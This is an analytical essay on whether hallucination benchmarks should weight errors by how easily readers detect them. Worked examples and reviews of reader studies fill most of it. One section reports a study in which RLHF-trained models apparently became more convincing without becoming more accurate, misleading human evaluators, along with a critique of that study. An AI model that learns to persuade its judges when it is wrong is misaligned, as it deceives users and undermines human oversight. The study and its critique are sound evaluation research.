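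The mix of true and false claims also affects the result. If half of the claims are false, readers will probably become more suspicious than usual, and both rates will rise. Using the model's real error rate would avoid this, but at an error rate of 6%, each reader would judge about 16 true claims for every false one. One false claim in five is a reasonable compromise, especially if the researcher also tests the realistic mix on a smaller group and compares the results. Readers should see each claim inside its original answer, because the surrounding text can expose an error or make it more convincing. The researcher should tell them at the end which claims were false.

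### Why detection needs false alarms

A detection rate means nothing alone, since a reader who rejects everything has a perfect one. The false-alarm rate exposes this reader.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition a program's result must meet. For each of 26 short programs, the researchers took one correct and one incorrect assertion written by GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4. Some errors were subtle. For example, one incorrect assertion looked plausible but failed when a list contained the same number twice. Each of 86 programmers judged only ten assertions, because people in a pilot study had begun to lose attention after ten.

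The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones, so their false-alarm rate was 26% and their detection rate was 49%. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgment, at roughly 4 out of 5.

Some of the 49% were probably lucky rejections. Suppose that readers who don't notice an error reject it as often as they would reject a true claim. If *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of errors they really notice is:

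(*d* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

For the programmers this is 0.23/0.74, or 31%. For a group that rejected 49% of correct and incorrect assertions alike, it would be zero.

The corrected rate better describes how easy an error is to detect. The uncorrected rate is the right one for counting the false beliefs readers end up with, because a reader who rejects an error by luck still doesn't believe it. But that reader also rejects some true claims by luck, so a score built on the uncorrected rate should be reported with the false-alarm rate.

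### What 20 readers can show

If *n* readers judge a claim, the standard error of its detection rate *d* is √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n*). The table gives the results for 20 readers.

| True detection probability | Standard error (points) | Chance that none of the 20 notices the error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | almost zero |
| 20% | 9 | 1% |
| 10% | 7 | 12% |
| 5% | 5 | 36% |

A sample of 20 readers is enough to distinguish a glaring error from a subtle one, but not to weight either precisely. If 10 of the 20 notice an error, the true probability that a reader notices it could be from about 30% to 70%. If none of them does, it could still be as high as 14%. Halving the standard error would take 80 readers.

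A total over many errors is more precise than an estimate for a single error, because the random noise in the estimates partly cancels. This works only if the researcher adds up the estimates as they are. If a researcher labels every error that few readers caught as "subtle", then uses the same judgments to estimate how often people detect subtle errors, the result will be too low, because readers missed some of those errors by chance. Using half of the readers to sort the errors and the other half to estimate detection avoids this bias.

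Adding more claims doesn't average out differences between readers. If individual detection rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 20 readers will still have a standard error of 3.4 points. Spreading the claims over many readers is therefore better than having the same 20 judge them all.

### A worked example with two models

Two invented models each make 1,000 claims. Model A makes 40 glaring errors and 20 subtle ones, and Model B makes 5 glaring errors and 40 subtle ones. Informed readers detect 80% of the glaring errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Novices detect 20% and 5%. The basic weighted score gives each error a weight of 1 − *d*, so the total is the expected number of accepted errors:

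accepted errors = Σ (1 − *d*)

For informed readers, Model A's total is 40 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.9 = 26, and Model B's is 5 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.9 = 37.

| Score per 1,000 claims (lower is better) | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count of errors | 60 | 45 | B |
| Accepted by informed readers | 26 | 37 | A |
| Accepted by novices | 51 | 42 | B |
| Informed readers, with a minimum weight of 0.5 | 43 | 41 | B |

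Model A makes more errors, but informed readers catch most of them. Novices miss most errors of both kinds, so for them the weighted score ranks the models in the same order as the plain count.

For a mixed audience, the researcher can average the two groups' totals, weighted by each group's share of the users. If *x* is the share who are novices, Model A's total is 26 + 25*x* and Model B's is 37 + 5*x*. Model B is better when novices make up more than 55% of the users. Which model is better can therefore depend on who uses the product, and the developer is more likely to know that than an outside researcher.

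#### Adding a minimum weight

The basic score treats an error that everyone notices as harmless, but even an obvious error wastes time. A minimum weight *a*, between 0 and 1, corrects this:

weight = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

An error still counts as 1 if nobody notices it, but only as *a*, the minimum weight, if everybody does. The formula gives the expected harm from an error if an accepted error does 1 unit of harm and a discovered one does *a* units. For example, if discovering an error wastes six minutes and accepting it wastes an hour, *a* is 0.1.

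A model's total is *a* times its plain count plus (1 − *a*) times its accepted errors. With *a* at 0.5, the totals for informed readers are 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 26 = 43 for Model A and 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 37 = 41 for Model B. The two models tie when 60*a* + 26(1 − *a*) = 45*a* + 37(1 − *a*), which gives *a* = 11/26, or about 0.42. Model A has the better score below that value, and Model B has the better score above it. For novices, Model B is better at every value of *a*.

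The value of *a* can determine the ranking, so a researcher should set it in advance from an estimate of the harm errors cause, or report the value at which the ranking changes. To make serious errors count for more, a researcher can also multiply each error's weight by a severity score.

#### Adding the true claims that readers reject

False alarms can also change the ranking. Suppose the basic weights apply again, and rejecting a true claim carries a penalty of *b*, compared with 1 for accepting a false one. If informed readers reject 10% of each model's true claims, they reject 94 from Model A and 95.5 from Model B, which hardly affects the comparison. But glaring errors may make readers suspicious of the rest of an answer. If they reject 12% of Model A's true claims and 10% of Model B's, the totals are about 113 and 96, and Model A's advantage of 11 accepted errors disappears once *b*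 exceeds 0.64. The researcher should therefore measure false alarms separately for each model.

#### How many claims the comparison needs

Even with perfect knowledge of the detection rates, 1,000 claims per model would be too few to settle the comparison in this example, because the number of errors varies from sample to sample. For informed readers, the difference of 11 accepted errors has a standard error of about 7, and a difference of that size would need roughly 1,500 claims per model to be statistically significant. The difference of 15 in the plain count has a standard error of about 10 and would need about 1,700 claims per model. These figures treat claims as independent, but errors in the same answer often occur together, so real comparisons will need more claims.

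Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the choice of claims. The standard error of the difference is 7.0 with 20 readers per error and 7.1 with five. A researcher who only wants to compare models should use fewer readers per error and check more claims. Using 20 or more readers per error makes sense when the aim is to learn which errors people miss.

### The human false positive rate

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure close to the one in the basic score. Its human false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people judge to be correct, which equals 1 − *d* and is the same as the overreliance rate. The name is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, which concerns right answers that people reject.

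The researchers studied how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects this rate. In RLHF, a developer trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a program that imitates their judgments, rate highly. The tasks were answering questions about a long story and writing programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer, and experienced programmers had ten to judge a program. They rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance. Counting undecided ratings of 50% as rejections raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

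After RLHF, people approved more of the models' outputs, but the share that was correct barely rose. The human false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that people approved, rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% for programs. People's overall error rate also rose in all three cases, so any drop in the number of correct outputs they rejected was too small to offset the wrong ones they approved.

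Wen and colleagues computed the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, which makes the comparison fair because people judge both versions on the same questions. A detectability-weighted score can't use this restriction, because it leaves out every error that only one version makes, and a model should get credit for errors it has stopped making. The researchers also didn't compare people of different ability, so the study gives one rate for each task, but a score would need one for each group of readers.

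In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary RLHF caused the change. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The program that rewarded the answers wasn't given the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to give convincing answers.

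Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the training for one version of the story task, using the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little but didn't show the original pattern, so the missing text may not be the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the experiment with human judges.

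A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that they withheld the story to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The first point is weak, because a developer who noticed that most questions had become unanswerable would presumably fix the problem. The second describes many real readers well.

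The dispute doesn't invalidate the measure, because people did make more mistakes judging the later outputs, whatever had made those outputs more convincing. But the size of that increase is a poor guide to how RLHF affects commercial models, because their developers have good reason to give them the whole text.

### Can automatic detectors stand in for readers?

Paying readers to check answers is expensive, and every new model makes new errors. A program that predicted which errors people miss would save most of the cost. Programs that detect hallucinations already exist, and many of them run the same question through a model several times and flag answers that change.

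*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well this works for different errors. The researchers asked four small models factual questions from three collections, asking each question three times. They called an error a "ghost" if most of the three wrong answers agreed and "flickering" if they didn't. Asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered baseball three times, when the right answer was football. Asked who composed "The Mission", it answered "various", James Horner and The Doors, when the right answer was Ennio Morricone.

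A detector based on disagreement separated flickering errors from right answers with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.96. For ghosts the AUC was only 0.34 to 0.55, no better than guessing or worse. Darshan and colleagues stress that much of this gap follows from the definitions, since the detector uses nearly the same information used to sort the errors into the two kinds. They therefore measured how much the full responses varied in wording and in meaning. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, but flickering errors remained easier to detect for all four models on all three collections.

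These results don't show which errors people find hard to detect, because the study had no human readers. Those errors probably differ from the ones that are hard for the detector. A chatbot user normally sees only one answer, so they can't know whether the model would have given another. Readers who know nothing about the two subjects might find "James Horner" just as believable as "baseball", although the detector would flag the first much more easily. But anyone who follows Japanese football would notice the error about Noto at once, however often the model repeated it.

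The paper does give a reason not to apply error weights from one model to another. Ghosts made up 16% to 77% of errors, depending on the model and the collection. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, both failed on 347 questions, and on 181 of these LLaDA's error was a ghost but Dream's was flickering. How easily a program can detect an error therefore depends on the model as well as the question. The same is probably true for readers, since two models can give different wrong answers to one question, and one may be far more plausible than the other.

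Detectors can also miss errors that people catch. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), an automatic detector missed 1.1% of the overt numerical errors that human annotators had marked, but 46.6% of a subtler kind, such as a bare "3.3 billion" that the annotators judged unfounded. The comparison covered only 50 samples, and annotators looking for errors notice more than ordinary readers do. Still, a score that used this detector instead of people would have given too much weight to errors that at least some people can see.

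#### Language models as simulated readers

Another option is to ask a language model how hard an error would be for people to detect. Exam designers have tried something similar to avoid testing every new question on people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to predict the difficulty of exam questions and compared the predictions with real students' results. The average rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relationship. It was 0.41 for mathematics but only 0.13 for medical questions. Telling the models to imagine a weak student had inconsistent effects. The models' predictions also matched one another more closely than they matched the students' results, so agreement among several models would not show that their estimates were accurate.

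*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports much better results for school mathematics, where simulated students predicted difficulty with correlations of up to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 in three school grades. Models that were weaker at mathematics usually made better simulated students, perhaps because a model that solves every problem makes too few mistakes to imitate a student. But the simulated students' most common wrong answer matched the real students' for only about 31–47% of questions, little better than chance. This result matters more for a detectability score, because the score depends on which falsehoods people believe.

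The results for medicine again look less promising. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) concludes that the models' predictions of difficulty are not good enough to replace testing on people, but could help flag questions for review. Simulated readers could similarly help select which errors to show to more human readers.

#### Correcting an imperfect stand-in

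A program that predicts readers' judgments poorly can still be useful if the researcher knows how poorly. Choi and colleagues give a formula for programs that judge whether answers are right, and it applies equally to a program that predicts whether a reader will notice an error. Let *s* be the share of noticed errors that the program flags as noticeable, *α* the share of missed errors that it flags, and *q* the share of a new model's errors that it flags. The average detection rate for the new model is then:

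*d* = (*q* − *α*) / (*s* − *α*)

Suppose the program flags 80% of the errors that readers noticed and 40% of those they missed. If it flags half of a new model's errors, readers' estimated detection rate for that model is (0.5 − 0.4)/(0.8 − 0.4), or 25%. Using the program's flag rate directly would give 50%.

To apply the correction, the researcher must test human readers to estimate *s* and *α*. Dividing by the small difference between *s* and *α* magnifies any mistake, so here a mistake of 4 points in *q* becomes a mistake of 10 points in *d*. The formula also assumes that *s* and *α* stay the same for the new model, which the results on ghosts make doubtful.

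Choi and colleagues found that an automatic judge rarely saves human work even in its original role. They had eight models judge one another's answers to text-based exam questions, which gave 56 pairs. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed for a given precision in only six of these pairs, and in none when the questions included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

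### Testing readers before and after

A different design skips the claims and tests what people know. Readers answer a set of questions alone, then see the model's answers, then answer the same questions again. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers are right at first. After reading, people correct 41 of the 60 wrong answers and spoil 6 of the 40 right ones, which means that they change them to wrong ones:

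right after = 40 + 41 − 6 = 75

*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) used such a design to study 397 conversations about political issues between 152 people and a chatbot. It defined knowledge gain as the score after the conversation minus the score before it, and confidence change in the same way. In the example, the gain is 35 points. It would also be 35 if 35 answers had been corrected and none spoiled, so the six spoiled answers can't be detected from the gain alone.

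*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common measure called the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. It measures how much people rely on a model but not whether they are right to. Researchers should therefore report switches from wrong to right answers separately from switches from right to wrong ones.

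Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did so for 46 physicians who answered questions about skin diseases. Each answered 16 questions, saw an AI assistant's answers with their sources, and could then change their own. Of the 736 answers, 521 were right at first. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, which raised the share of right answers from 70.8% to 82.6%.

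The paper also gives figures for only the cases in which advice could have made a difference. When physicians had been wrong and the advice was right, they adopted it in 64.3% of cases. In 48 cases they had been right and the advice was wrong, and they kept their answer in 64.6% of these and gave it up in the other 17. Physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones in all, so the remaining six must come from cases where the assistant was right too. Some people evidently change an answer just because they get a second chance. A before-and-after test needs a control group that answers twice without seeing the model's answers, and this study had none.

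#### How starting knowledge affects the gain

The same model can help one group of readers and harm another. In the invented example, readers correct 68% of their wrong answers and spoil 15% of their right ones. At the same rates, better-informed readers who start with 80 right answers out of 100 would correct about 14 and spoil 12, ending with about 82. Readers who start with 90 right answers would correct about 7 and spoil about 14, ending with about 83. Anyone who starts with more than 82 right answers would end up worse off at these rates. In practice, people who know more will probably spoil fewer answers, but the model could still affect them differently, so this design also needs groups based on knowledge.

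#### Measuring changes in confidence

A reader who was already wrong may become surer after the model agrees, and this harm doesn't show up as a changed answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) measures changes in confidence with log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a belief is true and the probability that it is false. A move from 50% to 80% and one from 80% to 94% both roughly quadruple the odds, so they count about equally. Participants in that study moved towards a model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had noticed something about the errors that a count of changed answers might have missed.

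### What each design costs and misses

The table compares the two designs for the invented models, with 1,000 claims from each model, one in five of them false, and 20 readers per error.

| | Judging single claims | Testing before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Expert work | Checking 2,000 claims to find 105 errors | Writing questions and an answer key |
| Reader work | About 10,500 judgments for each group of readers | Two answers to each question, and a control group |
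| Work for a new model | Finding its errors and testing them on readers | Repeating the test with its answers |
| What it measures | Which errors readers miss | Whether readers end up better informed |
| What it misses | Omissions, abstentions and the value of true claims | False details that no question covers |

At 40 claims per person, 10,500 judgments would take about 260 readers for each group. With five readers per error, each group would need only about 66, but this would give much less information about any single error.

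A before-and-after test is simpler to run, but it makes small differences between models hard to detect. If readers answer 2,500 questions with each model and get about 75% right, the difference between the two final scores has a standard error of 1.2 points, even if every answer is independent. The invented models differ by only 11 accepted errors per 1,000 claims, or 1.1 points, which a test of this size would probably miss.

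Judging single claims also has a serious gap, because it doesn't count what an answer leaves out. A model that abstains on every question makes no errors, so it gets a weighted error score of zero, the best possible, while a before-and-after test would show that its readers had learned nothing. The same test can catch a dangerous omission, as in the advice about the life-threatening headache, if it includes a question about what the patient should do next. It wouldn't show which sentence had misled readers, but a researcher could find that out by giving the same readers the answer again after the final test and asking them to mark every claim they doubt.

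## Should benchmarks weight errors by detectability?

Weighting errors by detectability is feasible but expensive, so benchmark designers need a good reason to do it. Unattributed arguments below are inferences from the experiments and calculations above, not published positions.

### The case for weighting

An error that a reader notices mostly wastes the reader's time, but an unnoticed one leaves a false belief that the reader may act on or repeat. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a way to measure how reliable users find a model, points out that the usual labels for hallucinations don't capture this difference. They are based only on comparing the text with a reference, so an error gets the same label whether a user notices and discounts it or acts on it.

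Fallis (2008) makes a similar argument about encyclopedias in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*. He argues that inaccurate information is a less serious problem if people can tell it is inaccurate. He therefore judges a source by both its reliability and its verifiability, meaning how easily people can determine whether its information is accurate. The argument is stronger for chatbots, because people often ask them about things they don't know.

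A plain error count can also give too much credit for fixing obvious errors. Fallis discusses the philosopher P. D. Magnus's worry that Wikipedia's volunteers quickly remove spelling mistakes and implausible claims, which would have warned readers to be careful. A developer who fixes the errors users complain about may likewise remove a chatbot's warning signs. Fallis replies that spelling mistakes don't predict inaccuracy, and that a claim one person finds implausible may mislead another. Removing glaring errors is therefore still an improvement, but a smaller one than the plain count suggests for readers who would have caught them. The count can even favour the model whose errors are more convincing, as it did for informed readers in the example with two invented models.

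### Judging a practice by the beliefs it produces

Goldman's essay *Social Epistemology* (1999) provides a philosophical basis for this argument. It summarises his book *Knowledge in a Social World*, which judges social practices by whether they increase or decrease the true beliefs of the people who use them. A practice that raises someone's confidence in a claim from 40% to 80% produces a gain if the claim is true and a loss if it is false.

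Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, describes a simpler version of Goldman's scale for yes-or-no questions. Believing the truth is worth 1, having no opinion 0.5, and rejecting the truth 0. Suppose that readers start with no opinion, believe every answer they accept, and go back to having no opinion when they reject one. Their average gain per question is then:

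gain = ½ × (right answers accepted − wrong answers accepted) / all questions

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and two readers accept all the right answers. The reader who notices five of the 20 errors gains 0.325, and the one who notices 15 gains 0.375. The second reader gains more because only accepted errors cancel out right answers. Apart from the factor of ½, the formula is the AA-Omniscience index (right answers minus wrong ones) restricted to the answers that readers accept.

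Goldman's essay *Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2000) doesn't discuss benchmarks, but it extends the same test to communication technologies and to gatekeepers such as editors and referees. A chatbot resembles a communication technology, and a benchmark that determines which chatbot people get to use resembles a gatekeeper.

However, the test supports measuring readers' beliefs more than it supports weighting errors, because it counts the true beliefs a model produces, which a weighted error score leaves out. The test also gives full credit for a right answer that a reader accepted without thinking. *Truth and Weak Knowledge in Goldman's Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2009) criticises this feature of Goldman's theory, arguing that if knowledge is merely true belief, it may lose its connection with epistemic value. Goldman also allows that other values can outweigh intellectual ones. For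 example, a false belief about a drug dose is worse than one about a treaty, although his scale counts them equally.

### Does truth depend on the audience?

A factuality score can vary with the audience even though a false statement is false whoever reads it, because weighting changes only how much each false statement counts. One that fooled everybody would count in full. Goldman holds that a proposition is normally true or false whether or not anyone believes it, and remarks that a consensus that the earth is flat would be no notable intellectual achievement. He also judges practices by what people come to believe, which is compatible with that view of truth.

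The plain count also depends on human judgment. In *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI news reporting, experts who checked claims agreed only moderately, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence covered enough countries to support the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. A fact-checker also reviewed over 200 claims that experts had marked true but an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60% of these cases, the flag was correct or the claim was identifiably ambiguous.

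This disagreement doesn't support weighting, because a weighted score starts from the same labels. But the objection does mean that designers shouldn't call a weighted score a factuality score, because it measures how far a model misleads particular readers.

### Readers differ, and they change

A detection rate describes particular readers at a particular time. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, a briefing on persuasive strategies raised the chance that people rated a true claim above a false one from 76% to 80%, although the average gap between the two ratings did not change significantly. Publicity about a specific error could well have a larger effect on how often readers detect it.

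A change in how well readers detect errors affects a ranking only if it affects the models differently. If readers become half as likely to miss every error, every model's weighted total halves and the order stays the same. But if publicity teaches readers to spot only the mistakes that one model tends to make, only that model's total falls. Researchers can therefore compare models tested on the same readers in the same month, but they shouldn't compare a new total with one from two years ago.

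Goldman faces a similar difficulty. He concedes, in a passage Olsson quotes, that a practice's track record may be partly accidental and that its future performance is extremely difficult to predict. Olsson proposes using computer simulations. For chatbots, that would require simulated readers who accept the same falsehoods as real people, and language models don't yet imitate people well enough. For now, the only good solution is to repeat the human tests from time to time, which adds to the cost.

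### Glaring errors instead of fewer errors

Suppose readers notice 20% of a model's 100 errors, so the weighted total is 80. If the developer made the same errors obvious enough for readers to notice 80% of them, the total would fall to 20. Removing 75 of the original errors would lower the total by the same amount.

A developer who can identify errors well enough to make them obvious can usually correct them or have the model abstain instead. But when the developer knows only that an answer is doubtful, readers benefit from seeing that doubt. *HILL* (2024) describes a tool that tries to help users detect hallucinations instead of reducing their number.

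A cruder method would be to make every answer look unreliable. Fallis, in *On verifying the accuracy of information*, lists presentation as one of four things to consider when checking information. A sloppy style might therefore lead readers to reject more errors, but they would reject more right answers too. The trick would show up in the false-alarm rate, and the plain count would still be 100. A minimum weight of 0.5 would also limit the reward, since the total would fall only from 90 to 60.

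### The harm that noticed errors do

Someone who notices an error may stop using a system that would have served them well. Goldman's scale allows a rough estimate of this loss. If the reader who gains 0.325 per question would gain only 0.25 from the alternative, and leaves with 100 questions still to ask, they lose 7.5, as much as they would lose from accepting 15 errors at 0.5 each. If one in 50 noticed errors makes a reader leave, the average loss per noticed error is 0.15. That is 30% of the loss from an accepted error, so the minimum weight should be 0.3.

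The one-in-50 figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. *Do No Harm?* (2026) concludes that users rarely recognize or penalize clinical errors. It scored 1,000 popular medical chatbots on four automatic measures of hallucination and compared the scores with the number of conversations each chatbot had. The rank correlations were between −0.03 and 0.01, where 0 means no relationship. Hallucination scores were also unrelated to positive or negative reviews. The conclusion may be right, but automatic measures of hallucination are imperfect, and a noisy measure will correlate weakly with everything.

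Readers who stop using a chatbot because they notice errors are harmed only if they turn to a worse source. Someone who switches to a good doctor is better off. Fallis makes this point about Wikipedia, which he thinks people should compare with the websites they would otherwise read, not only with *Encyclopedia Britannica*. Some noticed errors also help, because they prompt the reader to check the next answer.

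### Answers that no person reads

A software agent may book a flight or change a file based on a model's answer before any person sees it. Human detection rates do not apply to such answers. If nothing else checks them either, the detection probability is zero, every error gets a weight of 1, and the weighted score equals the unweighted count.

If a second program does the checking, researchers can use that program's detection rate instead. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) asked six language models to find hallucinations in real conversations. Only two found more than half, and the best missed nearly 30%. The six included fairly small models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), on how errors spread between cooperating models, notes that a model used as a judge may fail in the same ways as the model it judges.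 Researchers would therefore have to derive the weights from the particular pair of models in use. Those weights would be a poor guide to what people notice, because a person might easily spot an error that the checking program misses.

### Whose ignorance counts

A single weighted score has to average over readers with different knowledge, which can hide that some of them end up worse off. Olsson repeats an example of Goldman's in which a practice raises four people's mean confidence in a true claim from 55% to 75%. The practice does well on Goldman's test, even though the person who was most confident at first drops from 90% to 60%.

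Weighting errors by audience size has a similar effect. Fallis notes that errors in rarely read Wikipedia entries can do less harm because they reach fewer people. This is true of total harm, but with this weighting, errors about a rare disease would barely affect the score, even though the few people who ask about it may depend heavily on the answers.

Counting all errors equally is also a value judgment, but other weights can be harder to inspect. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a test for models that handle images as well as text, infers the severity of each false claim from an automatic judge's output and also uses a "risk-aware" total meant to reflect real-world impact. A user who disagrees with the judge's severity ratings can't easily undo them. *New sources of inaccuracy?* treats "acceptable error" as something people negotiate across settings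 and audiences, and asks communication researchers to study how they do it. If so, benchmark designers have no special authority to decide which errors are acceptable. They can avoid most of the problem by reporting scores for each group of readers separately, so that users can apply their own weights.

### Adapting answers to the user

A developer could instead use detectability to change the answers. A model that knew what a user understood could warn novices about doubtful claims and omit the warnings for experts. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) includes user expertise, the use, and the level of trust among the factors that determine how much harm a hallucination does. This is a reason to treat users differently, but it doesn't show that a model can do so well. Nobody appears to have tested this on people with known levels of knowledge.

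Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, half of users are novices, and novices notice 10% of errors while experts notice 80%. Suppose also that a warning leads the user to spend three minutes on a check that always finds any error. The table shows how often the model must guess a user's level correctly to do better than it would by treating everyone alike.

| Time lost by accepting an error | Expected loss without a warning: novice | Expected loss without a warning: expert | Correct guesses needed |
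|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 0.4 minutes | None: warn nobody |
| 1 hour | 5.4 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 57% |
| 2 hours | 10.8 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 93% |
| 5 hours | 27 minutes | 6 minutes | None: warn everybody |

Adapting the warnings to the reader's expertise is thus worthwhile only when an error would do moderate harm. As the harm grows, mistaking a novice for an expert does more damage, so the model has to be nearly certain that a reader is an expert before leaving out the warning. Once the harm is great enough, it should warn everyone.

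Models may not be good at guessing a user's expertise. Someone who uses a technical term may have learned it an hour ago, and an expert in one branch of medicine may be a novice in another. Asking people to rate their own expertise doesn't solve the problem, because these ratings are a poor guide to what they know. Treating a user as an expert is also flattering, and Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion. Users whom a model mistakes for experts might therefore be especially ready to believe it.

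Weighting errors by detectability creates a different risk for experts, who could receive many poor answers that the model would withhold from anyone else. If the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If the developer then multiplies the penalty by the chance that the user misses the error, the penalty for the novices in the example falls to 2.7 times the reward and the threshold to 73%. For the experts, the penalty falls to 0.6 times the reward and the threshold to 38%.

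Some experts would welcome rough guesses because they can tell the good ones from the bad. But the calculation holds only if they still notice 80% of errors when there are many more of them, and a tired physician may not. The errors the physician misses can harm a patient who never saw the answer. A sensible compromise is to adapt the warnings and explanations to the user's expertise but keep the same standard of accuracy for everyone, and to let users see and change the level of expertise the model has assumed.

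### Four policies

Benchmark designers can keep the plain count of errors, replace it with a score weighted by detectability, or keep the count and also publish which errors each group of readers accepted. They can also leave detectability out of the score and penalize errors that the model states confidently.

| Policy | What it requires | Main risk | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plain count | Correct answers or expert checks | Treats convincing errors like obvious ones | Comparing models for unknown readers or for software |
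| Replace it with a weighted score | Reader tests for every new model | Hides the number of errors and the choice of readers | Comparing models for one product with well-known users |
| Publish accepted errors by group beside the count | Reader tests for every group and model | High cost, and figures that go out of date | Approving a model for a given public |
| Penalize confident errors | Correct answers and a rule for what counts as confident | Too many hedges and refusals | Training a model |

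#### Comparing models

For a public ranking, the plain count of errors is the best default, because readers have very different levels of knowledge and any single set of weights would suit only some of them. The count should show abstentions separately. A company choosing a model for its own staff is in a better position to use weights, because it can test them. Even then, it gains little by discarding the plain count, which it needs to calculate the weighted score.

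#### Training a model

A weighted score is poorly suited to training. Training requires judging far more answers than people could read, so a program would have to predict which errors readers miss. If the program wrongly rated some kind of convincing error as obvious, training would tend to produce more errors of that kind.

A benchmark can penalize confident errors without involving readers. Kim and colleagues recommend separating confident errors from expressed uncertainty, and some of their results suggest that models have room to improve. They tested two fairly small models with several instructions, then added one that invited the model to say "I don't know". Among the questions the models got wrong, the share of confident errors that no rewording corrected fell from 36% to 4%, while the share classed as uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. These figures make the method look better than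 it is, because a single expression of doubt was enough to reclassify a question. Errors that some rewording did correct were the largest group, and their share hardly changed (62% and 64%).

The rule for what counts as confident has to be strict, or models will learn to hedge without admitting doubt. Alansari and Luqman told their annotators to count a false answer as a hallucination even if it included a phrase such as "many people believe". The penalty can also make a model withhold more right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* warns that reported reductions in hallucinations often reflect only a greater tendency to refuse. It recommends that researchers publish the full curve of usefulness against error rate and show that a new method is more useful than the old one at the same error rate.

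A confidence penalty is still the same for two equally confident errors, even if one would fool nobody and the other would fool nearly everyone. A developer who trains a model with this penalty should therefore test the model on readers before releasing it to people who can't check its answers.

#### Approving a model for a given public

A health service has to decide whether a chatbot is good enough for its patients, which a ranking can't show. Suppose the service allows at most 40 accepted errors per 1,000 claims. Both of the invented models would pass for informed readers, with 26 and 37, and both would fail for novices, with 51 and 42. The service could then offer either model to its nurses but neither to its patients. It couldn't make that distinction from a plain count of 60 and 45 errors.

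The limit should depend on what patients would otherwise use. If they accept 70 false claims per 1,000 when they search the web and 42 when they use a chatbot, the chatbot is an improvement, and refusing to approve it would do harm. The service would also need the false-alarm rate, a measure of what the answers leave out, and a separate limit for errors that could cause serious injury.

Publishing the figures could help patients directly. Goldman and Moshe Shaked proved that people who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule move closer to the truth on average, if they correctly estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. For someone reading a chatbot's answer, the evidence is that the model made the claim and that nothing in it looked wrong. Their own experience is a biased guide to how often the model makes false claims that look right to them, but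 a test on people with similar knowledge could measure this.
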